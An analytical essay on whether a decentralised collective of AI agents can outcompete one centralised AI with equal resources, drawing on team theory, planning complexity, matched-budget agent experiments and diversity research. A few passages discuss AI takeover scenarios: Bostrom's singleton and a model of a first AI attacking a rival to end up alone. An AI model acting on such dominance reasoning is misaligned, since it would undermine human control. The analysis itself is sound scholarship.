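# Can a decentralised collective of agents outcompete a single centralised AI with equal resources?

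## What is being compared, and what equal resources means

Writers on very capable artificial intelligence (AI) tend to picture its future in one of two ways. Either a single system ends up in control of everything that matters, or many systems of roughly equal power trade, compete and form alliances, as firms and states do now. The blogger Beren calls these "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism", and the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call them unipolar and multipolar outcomes. Which one comes about may depend on accidents, such as who builds what first and who has more money. Leaving those accidents aside, the question here is whether a group of separate agents could beat one unified AI with the same resources.

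The owner of a data centre with ten thousand processors and a fixed supply of electricity could run it as one system, in which every processor works on part of a single plan and, at least in principle, whatever one part finds out is available to the rest. This is a single decision-maker, a system whose parts all serve one set of goals and one plan, wherever its hardware is. The owner could instead split the same machines among a thousand agents, with ten processors each, and let every agent decide for itself what to do next. These agents form a collective, which means they decide separately and affect each other through messages, shared records, trade or votes. None of them can simply give the others orders.

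There are three positions in the debate. The first is that the single decision-maker must at least match the collective, because it could imitate whatever the collective does without the coordination overhead, which is everything a group uses up or loses in sharing information, agreeing, waiting and correcting clashes. The second is that the collective wins, because diverse viewpoints find more solutions and separate agents survive errors that would ruin a single mind. The third is that the winner would be one system with many parts, whether it began as a single mind that divided itself or a group that merged.

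### What "centralised" runs together

An AI may be centralised in its goals, in where its decisions are made, or in its physical location, and it can easily be centralised in one of these ways but not another.

| Case | Goals | Who decides | Where the hardware is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre run as one system | One set | One plan for all parts | One building |
| One firm's copies of a model on three continents | One set | Each copy, for its own users | Three continents |
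| Agents of rival firms on one rented server | Several, in conflict | Each agent | One machine |
| An airport tower and the planes of rival airlines | Several | The tower, for take-off and landing | Spread over the sky |

Location is the least informative of the three. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, can perhaps move between computers while running, and can spread its parts over different kinds of hardware. The report defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and adds that one superintelligence may consist of millions of running copies. The bar is set that high partly so that the report doesn't have to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. Under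 this definition, either arrangement of the data centre could count as one superintelligence, which is convenient for forecasting but hides the difference at issue here.

The firm with copies on three continents shows that the difference depends on how the copies are coordinated, not where they run. As companies ordinarily run them, the copies have no access to each other's conversations, so they are many separate workers of the same make, neither a collective nor a single decision-maker. They would become a collective if they could read and write a common record while each still chose its own work. If one plan directed them all, they would be a single decision-maker.

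Governing a system is different from carrying out its actions. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) calls a system "centralized" if a small group of agents governs it and "concentrated" if a small group performs its complex actions. An army is centralised but not concentrated. Under central control, one component collects information and assigns the other components' actions. Under distributed control, each component chooses its own actions from what it observes and the messages it receives. A single decision-maker can use either. For example, a signal from the spinal cord pulls a person's hand off a hot stove before the brain can intervene, but this does not mean the hand has its own goals.

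Goals are the hardest of the three to observe from outside. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioural test, under which a group counts as one collective agent when treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. People often find it useful to describe a jazz ensemble or a market as wanting something, even though the ensemble has no leader and the market has no common objective. The same can hold inside one program. In an actor-critic system, a standard machine learning design, the actor picks the actions that the critic rates most highly, and the critic is trained only to rate actions accurately. Neither component maximises the real reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. Because anything, even a stone, "optimises" a goal that gives every outcome the same value, the paper also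 defines a non-trivial kind of agent, whose behaviour must differ between at least two situations. It also measures degrees of collective agency under different voting rules. The difference between a tightly knit collective and a single decision-maker is therefore probably a matter of degree, even if the two extremes are clear.

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine without rivals would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that arises because all advanced individuals come to share the same values, or because a moral code that its followers enforce spreads to everyone. A singleton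 "need not be monolithic" and could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, so the term does not specify whether the internal structure is centralised. A collective that defeated a unified AI and then kept all newcomers in check would therefore be a singleton, while a unified AI facing an equal rival would not.

### What equality fixes and what it leaves open

Equal resources means that both sides have the same total computing power, matter, energy and time. Computing power is the number of elementary operations the machines can perform in a given period, and matter includes both the machines and the raw material they work on. This condition rules out the trivial answer that the side with more resources wins, but the two sides can still differ in other ways.

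Equal resources do not guarantee equal information. A thousand agents in different towns may each have seen something that no one else has. If every agent has the same evidence, however, discussion gives an ideal reader of that evidence no further information about the right answer, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups of AI agents with single ones. Real systems are not ideal readers and can gain from more thinking, including through discussion. Pooling can matter a great deal when the evidence is scattered. Suppose three agents each see one toss of a fair coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd. They need all three results to work out the answer, because any two give no information about it.

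Two sides with equal computing power can still differ in skill. According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, better methods alone have cut the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If that rate held for both sides, a side whose methods were one year ahead could match the other with a third of the computing power. To isolate the effect of structure, a comparison has to give both sides the same methods, and most experimenters do this by building both from the same AI model. Organisation can't be held equal in this way, because it is a large part of what is being compared. So the defeat of a badly run collective is only weak evidence against collectives in general, and a clumsy single system's defeat is equally weak evidence against centralised systems.

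The biggest gap in the equal-resources condition is that it doesn't specify how computing power can be used. Genewein and colleagues observe that running more copies of a model does not make the individual model more intelligent, though it may be enough to run an organisation that is collectively far more capable than its members. Training a larger model takes more high-quality data as well as more machines. The same hardware can also let a model think faster or longer, which helps most when each step of the work depends on the one before. A long proof may be work of this kind, whereas a search through a million possible keys can easily be split among a thousand workers. If the single decision-maker can use ten thousand processors to run one much larger mind, the contest is between that mind and a thousand small ones. If it can only run more copies, the "single" side is itself a thousand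 copies following one plan, and the contest is between two ways of organising the same workforce. Many disagreements about the question arise because people have different versions of the contest in mind.

### Language-model agents and matched budgets

The most directly relevant experiments use language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent as having four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, tools such as web search or code execution, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. The agent acts, sees the result, adds it to the history and repeats. In a single-agent system, one instance of the model runs this whole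 loop, even if it also checks and criticises its own work. In a multi-agent system, several agents communicate by messages or through a shared memory, or follow a fixed procedure that coordinates them.

Every token takes computation to produce, so using more tokens on a task takes more computing power, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in a discussion of what such agents cost. Token counts are therefore a convenient measure of effort, at least for comparing systems that run the same model, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

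An often-quoted result shows why the comparison needs a common measure of resources. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic in which several instances of a model cooperate, did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. The figures do not show whether the gain came from cooperation or from the extra tokens. It is also unclear whether a single agent could have used that many tokens. Epoch AI argues that doing so in one continuous stretch of text would require abilities with long texts that models of the time lacked.

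Experimenters can match resources by giving one agent and a group the same budget of a stated resource. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, match thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent gets the whole budget for one train of thought. In their main multi-agent design, a planner breaks the question into steps, each step's worker gets an equal share of the budget and passes a message on, and a last component puts the answer together. The choice of what to count affects the comparison, because prompts fall outside the budget and so the tokens workers use to read each other's messages don't count towards it.

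Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that an experimenter might match: thinking tokens, all tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. No experiment can match all six at once, so he asks researchers to declare which they will match before they look at the results. By his accounting, if questions and answers are equally long, a debate in which five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again uses as many tokens as twenty independent attempts by one agent. Matching total tokens therefore gives the single agent twenty attempts against the group's ten answers. If the twenty attempts run side by side, they also finish sooner than the debate, because its second round can't start until the first ends.

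METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, distinguishes two ways to compare systems. One can fix the spending and compare scores, which corresponds to the question about equal resources. Or one can fix a score and compare the least each side must spend to reach it. This second method shows which side is cheaper, but it gives no finite figure for a side that never reaches that score.

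Even a well-matched experiment covers only part of the original question. The agents in these tests normally work for one user on one task, so the experiments test divided labour under a shared goal. Epoch AI expects later systems to include agents from different companies with competing interests, and an experimenter can learn rather little about those systems from a token budget.

### What it would mean to outcompete

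Outcompeting can mean doing a given task better, by giving a more accurate answer or the same answer sooner. Nearly all the experiments measure this, and it fits the example of the data centre with a month's work to do.

Outcompeting can also mean growing faster. The two sides then have equal resources only at the start. A side that grows 12% each period will, after forty periods, be about twice the size of a rival that grows 10%. Beren compares the process to strategy games in which a larger empire has more land, which gives it more science and soldiers, and so still more land. Small differences in efficiency therefore compound into large differences in size, provided that returns do not diminish as a side grows. Being better at a particular task matters only to the extent that it speeds growth.

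Prevailing in conflict is a third meaning. In Beren's games, the leading player can defeat each of the others one at a time and still lose to several of them together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a conflict between a first AI and a later one entirely in terms of time. The first AI ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes thirty days, the lag is fifteen and the defence takes three, the rival is ready on day eighteen and survives. Intelligence and wealth enter the model only through their effect on those times. If both sides start together, as equal resources would seem to require, the lag is zero and the outcome depends on whether an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence.

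The answer can depend on what "outcompete" means. A centralised AI might finish every task sooner, yet an enemy might be able to eliminate it by destroying one target, while a collective that lost a third of its effort to coordination might be very hard to destroy. The centralised AI might instead be harder to destroy if it could respond to an attack while the collective was still voting. It is also unclear what would count as a win for the collective. If one of its thousand agents outgrew and absorbed the others, and the original centralised AI lost, the winner would still be a single decision-maker.

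## The case for the single decision-maker

The main argument for the single decision-maker is that it could always copy the collective. For example, ten delivery vans in one town might each have a driver who sees only the street ahead and hears only what the other drivers choose to radio. A single controller that saw all ten streets and steered all ten vans could do whatever those drivers would have done.

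Any method the drivers use amounts to a policy, a rule that determines each driver's next action from what that driver has seen and heard. The controller has seen everything that any driver would have seen, so it can work out which messages the drivers would have sent and which turns they would have taken, and steer the vans the same way. If the drivers would have tossed a coin, the controller can toss one too. The controller can therefore follow any policy available to the drivers, as well as others, such as turning van three immediately because of what is in front of van eight. Since it can choose from all the drivers' policies and more, its best result is at least as good as theirs.

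This imitation argument allows for ties. If each van's best route depends only on its own street, the controller gains nothing by seeing the other nine. The argument also applies only to the best possible results, and a controller that plans badly can easily do worse than ten sensible drivers. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies something similar for agents that all have the same evidence. Matched-budget tests measure how far this result holds for language models.

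### Free information and free planning

Economists developed the comparison in team theory, which studies groups whose members share a goal but know different things. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began with a particularly simple form of organisation and later extended the theory with Roy Radner. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, explains why such a group would decentralise. If sending information cost nothing, the group could send every fact about its resources and methods to one place and compute the best allocation there in one go. Decentralisation is needed because moving information is costly, and Marschak aimed to include that cost in the theory.

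The imitation argument therefore assumes that sending information to the controller and orders back takes no time or resources, and that working out the joint plan takes none either.

An example with illustrative numbers, based on Arrow's model, shows what missing information can be worth. One manager holds copper and another holds steel. A machine part needs one unit of each and is worth 1, while either metal sells elsewhere for 0.4 a unit. Each manager has either one unit or three, with equal probability, and knows only her own stock. If both knew both stocks, each would deliver the smaller of the two amounts for parts and sell the rest, for an average payoff of 1.9. If they can't talk, their best rule is to deliver one unit each and sell whatever is left, for an average of 1.8. The information is therefore worth 0.1, and the managers should do without it if it costs more.

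Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied a larger case, in which a resource manager divides a scarce input among many enterprises. Each enterprise manager knows the details of her own production, and the resource manager knows the total supply. The managers can achieve complete communication either by telling each other everything or by reporting to a central planning board, which computes all the decisions and sends them back. Groves and Radner compared this with a much shorter exchange, in which the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it wants. As the number of enterprises grows, the percentage loss from using the short exchange instead of complete communication tends to zero. This result relies on production functions of a particular quadratic form, and the managers must follow rules that one designer has chosen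 for the whole team. Within those limits, a fully informed controller has little advantage over a large group whose members exchange a couple of numbers each.

### Ten agents and ten bits

A larger version of the three-coin puzzle makes it easy to count how much information must be moved. Each of ten agents sees one random bit, a 0 or a 1. All ten must press a red button if the total is odd and a green button if it is even, so every bit matters. Without messages, the best the agents can do is agree beforehand that everyone will press red, which succeeds half the time. If each agent guessed for itself, all ten would be right only once in 1,024 games on average.

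The agents can solve the problem by exchanging messages, but the number of messages depends on who sends them to whom. If all n agents tell each other their bits, each sends n − 1 messages. With a separate centre, each agent sends one message and receives one answer. Using one of the agents as the collector instead saves two messages, because it already has its own bit and doesn't need to send itself the answer.

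| Arrangement | Messages | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tells everyone | n(n − 1) | 90 | 999,000 | 1 |
| Separate centre | 2n | 20 | 2,000 | 2 |
| One member collects | 2(n − 1) | 18 | 1,998 | 2 |

A centre needs far fewer messages than a group in which everyone talks to everyone, and the gap widens quickly with size. But a centre still has to communicate, because its information starts out at the sensors and its orders have to reach the places where they are carried out. The controller of the vans needs cameras and radio links just as the drivers need radios. A collective can also use the arrangement that needs the fewest messages, by appointing a collector for this one question and going back to deciding separately once its members have the answer. A collective that sends all ninety messages is probably in a hurry, badly organised, or made up of members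 who don't trust a collector.

The single decision-maker might still use less computing power for each message. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that when processors can exchange only a little data, the receiver must use computing power to rebuild what the sender already had. The parts of one mind could copy whole intermediate results to each other, whereas people have to put theirs into words. However, separate agents could share this advantage if they had equally good connections, and they would still be a collective.

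The single decision-maker could also imitate the collective, and do equally well, without sending more messages than the drivers do. It would give each van the rule that its driver would have followed, and let the van act on that rule until there was a reason to intervene. This works only if it knows which rules to install, and defenders of the collective, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on local knowledge, doubt that it would. A single decision-maker that delegated this much would also start to resemble the one system with many parts that the third position predicts.

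### How hard it is to find the best plan

Working out good rules in advance can take an enormous amount of computation. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares how hard it is to plan for one agent and for several. The model world has a finite number of states. At each step the agents act, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the actions, and the team gets a reward. In the simplest version, one agent sees the state exactly, and in the partially observable version it gets only clues about the state. In the decentralised version, several agents each get their own clues, and each must choose its actions using only its own history of clues. In all three versions, the problem is to determine whether any policy earns at least a given expected total reward within a fixed number of steps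 (the finite horizon), which must be smaller than the number of states.

For one agent that sees everything, this planning problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with partial information, it is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially, but the known exact methods can take exponential time. For two or more agents with separate clues, Bernstein and his colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete. A plan can then be exponentially long, checking it can take exponential time, and finding it probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a problem of size 10, exponential growth gives 2^10, or 1,024, while doubly exponential growth gives 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. With three or more agents, the problem stays this hard even if their combined clues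 would reveal the exact state.

The problem is harder because no agent can see the others' clues. An agent's best action therefore depends on what the others would do in every situation they might be in. Their best actions depend in turn on that agent's whole rule for acting on its clues, so the planner has to choose all the rules together.

The proof for two agents uses a floor-tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a large floor at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a type of tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two answers couldn't belong to one correctly tiled floor, for example if neighbouring squares get tiles that don't match. The agents can be certain of never losing a point only if they follow a correct tiling of the whole floor, so finding a perfect plan means solving the entire puzzle. Twenty bits are enough to name any square on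 a floor of 1,024 by 1,024, but a plan for that floor has to cover more than a million squares. A controller that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

These results show how hard it is to find the best plan, but not how much a group loses by using a simple one. In the tiling game, the loss is tiny. Suppose both agents always name the tile that the rules require in the corner. They can go wrong only if the second square is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, which happens about twice in a million games on the large floor. Simple plans may do much worse on other problems, but we can't tell which ones from the complexity class alone.

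These results also apply to a single decision-maker whose parts can't communicate while acting, because the planner in the model works centrally, before the agents start, and the agents all share the same reward. If the parts could communicate freely, the decision-maker would face the PSPACE-complete problem instead, which is easier but still very hard. A controller also has to consider combinations of actions, and ten vans with five possible moves each have almost ten million combinations at every step. Assuming that either side can plan without using resources is therefore unrealistic, though the single decision-maker has the easier planning problem whenever communication uses few resources.

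### Bargaining, cheating and guarding against it

So far, the agents in the collective have all wanted the same thing. Groves and Radner deliberately leave out incentives and picture their managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximise the team's output. In separate work, however, Groves observes that people low in a large organisation's hierarchy may well pursue goals quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders know too little to monitor them.

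Agents with different goals use up resources bargaining over who does what and who gets what, cheating each other, and guarding against being cheated. If each enterprise manager cared only about her own output, she would have a reason to ask for more of the scarce input than she needed, and the resource manager would need inspectors. Cheating can also be hard to detect. In the game with ten bits, an agent that profits from the others' failure can report a 1 when it saw a 0, which reverses everyone's answer. The others can't detect the lie from the bits, because every combination is equally likely.

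Good rules can remove some of these problems. Groves and Radner mention profit rules that would make it worthwhile for self-interested managers to follow the efficient plan, although the price would have to depend on the quantity delivered, as it does with quantity discounts. Central control doesn't remove conflicts of interest by itself. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek modelled a firm in which self-interested division managers have the local information and can send messages that cost nothing. In their model, a greater need for coordination improves communication between the managers but worsens their communication with headquarters. Letting the managers decide can therefore work better even when coordination is extremely important. So the incentive argument supports a system whose parts share one set of goals much more strongly than it supports putting a boss in charge of parts with conflicting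 goals.

### Would AI remove the limit on the size of firms?

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could let firms become much larger. Large firms already have advantages over small ones because they can spread fixed costs over more sales, their networks become more useful as they grow, and monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost. But according to Wei Dai, firms eventually stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all the internal costs that come from differences in values would disappear. He sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

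One of his examples is a monopolist that doesn't know what its customers are willing to pay. Suppose a product costs 2 to make, and one customer values it at 10 and another at 5. If the monopolist must set one price, it earns 8 by charging 10 and selling one, but only 6 by charging 5 and selling two. So it charges 10, and the second customer goes without something worth more to her than it costs to make. Asking the customers wouldn't help, since both would claim to value the product at very little. Two copies of an AGI with the same goals could ask each other and get an honest answer.

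Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. An AI's modules need not have preferences of their own, so a project run by an AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe or hire away.

Rohin Shah replied that shared values don't give every worker the same information. In his experience of large companies, his goals hadn't conflicted with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Communicating such a plan might take a lot of resources even if workers were completely loyal, and they would still have different skills. Wei Dai expected these problems to be much smaller than those caused by conflicting values. He said a firm could also avoid most of them by adopting a model that the economist Robin Hanson describes, in which each division operates like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only on the rare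 occasions when coordination between divisions would be worthwhile.

Shah then pointed out that, under that model, divisions of one firm no longer compete with outside firms, so the owner loses the information from seeing which companies succeed and which fail. He guessed that the effect was small. Wei Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts for each division and close the ones whose losses outweighed their value to the rest. Shah thought this would be harder if each division had become the only supplier of what it made, though he wasn't sure that would happen.

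By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest are significantly larger than the other costs. Wei Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that perfectly matched values are compatible with quite poor coordination, and Dai couldn't find out which other factors Hanson had in mind. He also recalled that many intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and he called this a cautionary tale for arguments like his own. The disagreement depends on how much of a firm's coordination costs come from conflicting values, and nobody in the thread had measurements of that.

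Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services rather than one general agent. Wei Dai and Shah agreed that such services would probably have conflicts of interest. Wei Dai concluded that a single self-modifying agent would improve faster than a system of services with the same resources, because it wouldn't lose anything to those conflicts while doing the research. Even a lasting efficiency advantage need not eliminate the less efficient side, however. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country vanish, and Wei Dai conceded that without war it would survive, though with a shrinking share of resources and bargaining power.

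Wei Dai's reasoning counts against collectives whose members have different goals, but it may not support a single decision-maker over every collective. Copies of one AGI that share their goals but each decide for themselves what to do are a collective under the definitions used here, and they would also avoid the losses from bargaining and mistrust. The case for a single decision-maker over such a collective has to rely on more efficient communication or better use of the hardware.

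### One large mind or many small ones

Separate agents may use hardware inefficiently because each needs its own equipment. Every animal has to grow and maintain its own legs and immune system, and human professionals often study well into adulthood before they start work. Yudkowsky counts this schooling as duplicated mental labour, because each person has to relearn what others already know.

Software agents can avoid much of this duplication. A trained model can be copied with its skills in far less time than it takes to educate a person, and agents on the same machine can share one stored copy. Agents on separate machines do need separate copies, and each agent may have to read the same instructions and background material. Duplication also has some value, since a spare body is useful when the first one breaks.

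Many small minds may also be unable to do what one large mind can. A large enough flock of chickens has more brain tissue than a human, but no number of chickens could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. If mental abilities work this way, a single decision-maker that used all ten thousand processors for one mind could solve problems that a thousand minds with ten processors each would never solve, however well they cooperated.

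But the chickens differ from the mathematician in more than size, and so do the animals in Yudkowsky's evidence. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information. He argues for returns to size more indirectly. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra brain tissue had been of little use, our ancestors could have used better algorithms to do the same thinking with smaller brains and save energy. Their brains grew instead, so the extra tissue must have been worth the energy it used.

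Yudkowsky says one can infer very little from this about how much ability a larger brain adds if the algorithms stay the same, and that he knows relatively little about size as a form of investment. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that. The mathematician John von Neumann was vastly more productive than the average person, but his brain was not even twice as large.

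The other half of Yudkowsky's comparison is how well people combine their abilities. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against a "World Team" in which more than fifty thousand people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth master advised it, and a majority vote, usually of about five thousand people, decided each move. The team played far better than its best members would have individually, and its voters together had several thousand times as many synapses (connections between nerve cells) as Kasparov, but he won after four months and sixty-two moves.

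Kasparov's game against the World Team is weak evidence about AI collectives. In a later footnote, Yudkowsky reports that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forums during play, while the team had no access to his thoughts, and says this substantially weakens the evidence. Most of the voters also weren't strong enough to contribute much to any given move. Yudkowsky also says that a team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill to every member, which would have removed one of the human team's main handicaps.

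Yudkowsky claims that science progresses far more slowly than the growth in the number of scientists would suggest. An extra decade seems to help more than extra people. If this is because each discovery has to build on the one before, a single mind with more parallel hardware would run into the same limit. He thinks the more plausible explanations involve human bureaucracy and the scientific process, in which case the problem might disappear for AI systems, including groups of them. He adds that the sociology of science is not really his field.

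The comparison with chimpanzees can also support the opposite conclusion. The essay *AGIs as collectives* argues that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world. It attributes human dominance to millions of people accumulating knowledge through culture, which made the group much more intelligent than its members. Yudkowsky accepts that whatever share of human success comes from numbers and communication can't also be credited to the individual brain, but replies that even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra. Individual ability and collective learning both seem to matter, and a group may need a minimum of individual ability before more members or better communication help it much. Comparisons with chickens and chimpanzees can't settle where that minimum lies for a given problem, or whether a mind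 with a thousandth of the hardware would reach it.

### Efficient at what?

These arguments about efficiency apply only if we know which problem the two sides are solving. A single system can be more efficient than a group only if both can solve the problem. One processor can imitate many by doing their work in turn, but that is little help if the work would then take longer than the age of the universe. Conversely, a parallel solution can need more machines than anyone could build. Equal resources rule out the crudest case, one processor against many, because the single decision-maker has as many processors as the collective. But they don't guarantee that the same organisation is best for every problem.

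The difficulty is greater when nobody can say exactly what the problem is. Team theory assumes a known goal and known probabilities for everything the agents are uncertain about, and the imitation argument requires a score for ranking policies. A town that wants its parcels delivered can provide all of these. The right score is much less clear for a scientific community or a whole profession, whose members may be solving problems that no one has listed. Someone who replaced them with one efficient system would optimise for the listed problems and might not notice that others were no longer being solved.

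## The case for the collective

Defenders of the collective base much of their case on the fact that nobody can list every problem worth solving or know beforehand which approach to a problem will work. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep discoveries to come from diverse groups of AI agents working together. They share developers' ambition to build AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task, but think companies are pursuing it in the wrong form by training, testing and ranking one model at a time.

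### Searching without knowing where to look

On this account, hard problems have many solutions that look promising but lead nowhere. Researchers get stuck where their methods stop working. A colleague with different methods gets stuck in other places, so she can often continue from where the first researcher stopped. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used these constraints to work out the double helix.

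Diverse groups also keep unpopular hypotheses alive longer. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Early studies favoured acid, and research on bacteria almost stopped after an influential 1954 study seemed to rule them out. A few dissenters carried on, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for the bacterial explanation. Singer and Garzino Demo think that a more uniform community might have lost the hypothesis. When everyone is in close contact and uses the same methods, a misleading early result convinces them all, and nobody is left to collect the evidence that would correct it.

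They therefore recommend groups made of semi-independent clusters. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found some support for this in simulations. When agents differed in what they knew, the network did best in the long run if agents with similar knowledge were neighbours, because this preserved the differences across the network. When agents differed in ability, it was better to place those of different ability together.

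The last benefit is that some members of a group can be cautious while others take risks. Sceptics have argued that a language model trained on the evidence available in the late nineteenth century would have declared powered flight impossible. The *New York Times* had estimated that developing it would take one million to ten million years. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that the Wright brothers belonged to a community in which most engineers could remain cautious while a few pursued a long shot. One person trying to play both roles would probably not do either very well.

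A reward system can produce this division without a planner. Suppose ten laboratories study the cause of ulcers, which on the evidence is 80% likely to be acid and 20% likely to be bacteria. The laboratories that back the right cause will share one prize. If all ten study acid, each can expect 0.08 of a prize. A laboratory that switched to bacteria would have a 20% chance of the whole prize, so one switches, and then another. With eight on acid and two on bacteria, each expects 0.1 of a prize and none would gain by moving. If every laboratory had backed the likelier cause, none would have studied bacteria. Singer and Garzino Demo want to reward AI agents in a similar way for succeeding where others didn't look.

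A single decision-maker that owned all ten laboratories could also assign two of them to bacteria, but it would do so only if it thought the bacterial hypothesis had a reasonable chance. If it had read the 1954 study and put the chance at zero, it would assign none. When the laboratories judge separately, one dissenter is enough to keep the hypothesis under investigation. This is a good argument for a collective whose members actually judge differently, though according to the third position, one system could maintain such disagreements internally.

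The historical evidence is weaker than the argument about mechanisms. A real, diverse scientific community believed the wrong explanation of ulcers for decades. Stories of vindicated dissenters also leave out the people who spent their careers on unpopular hypotheses that were false, and any comparison with equal resources would have to include the time they spent.

Singer and Garzino Demo also argue mainly against reliance on a single model, and a single decision-maker could run many different models. One arrangement they recommend is a centrally controlled hierarchy, in which a "Principal Investigator" agent breaks up a goal, assigns the parts to specialists and combines their results. Their "scientific ecosystems" are much closer to a collective. Separate groups of agents with different or even competing goals publish results to a shared database, and other groups try to replicate them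 without seeing how the work was done. Singer and Garzino Demo prefer ecosystems for innovation because a cautious manager in a hierarchy might suppress a wild idea before anyone had developed it.

They describe three ways to make agents differ. A designer can make each agent's choice of words more random, instruct agents to reason from different perspectives (as an economist and as a political theorist, for example), or build them with different training data and architectures. They expect agents with different training data and architectures to be the least likely to make the same mistakes.

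Diversity causes misunderstandings and personal tension in human groups. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid most of these problems and need only extra computation, which they call manageable and often negligible. They don't measure it, and if the collective and the centralised AI have equal resources, even a modest amount could decide the result.

### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

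The best-known formal support for their view is a simulation and a theorem that Hong and Page (2004) presented in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The simulation places searchers on a circle of 2,000 points, each of which represents a possible solution and has a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has three step lengths. For example, a searcher with steps of 3, 7 and 12 that starts at point 500 checks point 503 and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks 7 points ahead of its current position, then 12, and repeats the cycle until none of its steps leads to a better point. A group works as a relay, in which each searcher starts where the previous one stopped. The group stops only at a point that none of its members can improve on.

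Hong and Page ranked every possible searcher by its average result and compared a group of the best with a group they had picked at random. These are the average scores over fifty trials:

| Group size | Longest step allowed | Best searchers | Random searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best searchers tended to have the same step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The random group won in 97.6% of their 1,000 runs, though its average score was only about 2% higher.

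The theorem is supposed to explain this result. It has four assumptions:

1. A searcher never ends at a worse solution than the one it started from, and restarting it from its stopping point changes nothing.
2. The problem is difficult, so every searcher misses the best solution from at least one starting point.
3. The pool of searchers is diverse. At every solution except the best, at least one searcher in the pool will move somewhere else.
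4. One searcher has a better average result than any other.

Searchers are drawn at random from the pool, where every type has some chance of being drawn and can be drawn more than once. As in the simulation, a group gets stuck only where all its members would. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N and a smaller N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn searchers do better together than the best N₁ out of N drawn searchers. The proof makes both numbers large. A large enough random group contains every type, so it always reaches the best solution. If N is much larger still, the best N₁ are all copies of the best searcher, so that group gets stuck wherever the best searcher would alone.

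The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem is false as stated, because two solutions can have the same value. A searcher that moves from one to the other satisfies the diversity assumption without improving anything, and a whole group can stay on that pair without ever reaching the best solution. The theorem becomes true if no two solutions have the same value, but Thompson considers this version trivial because it assumes that the whole pool always succeeds and that its best member alone sometimes fails.

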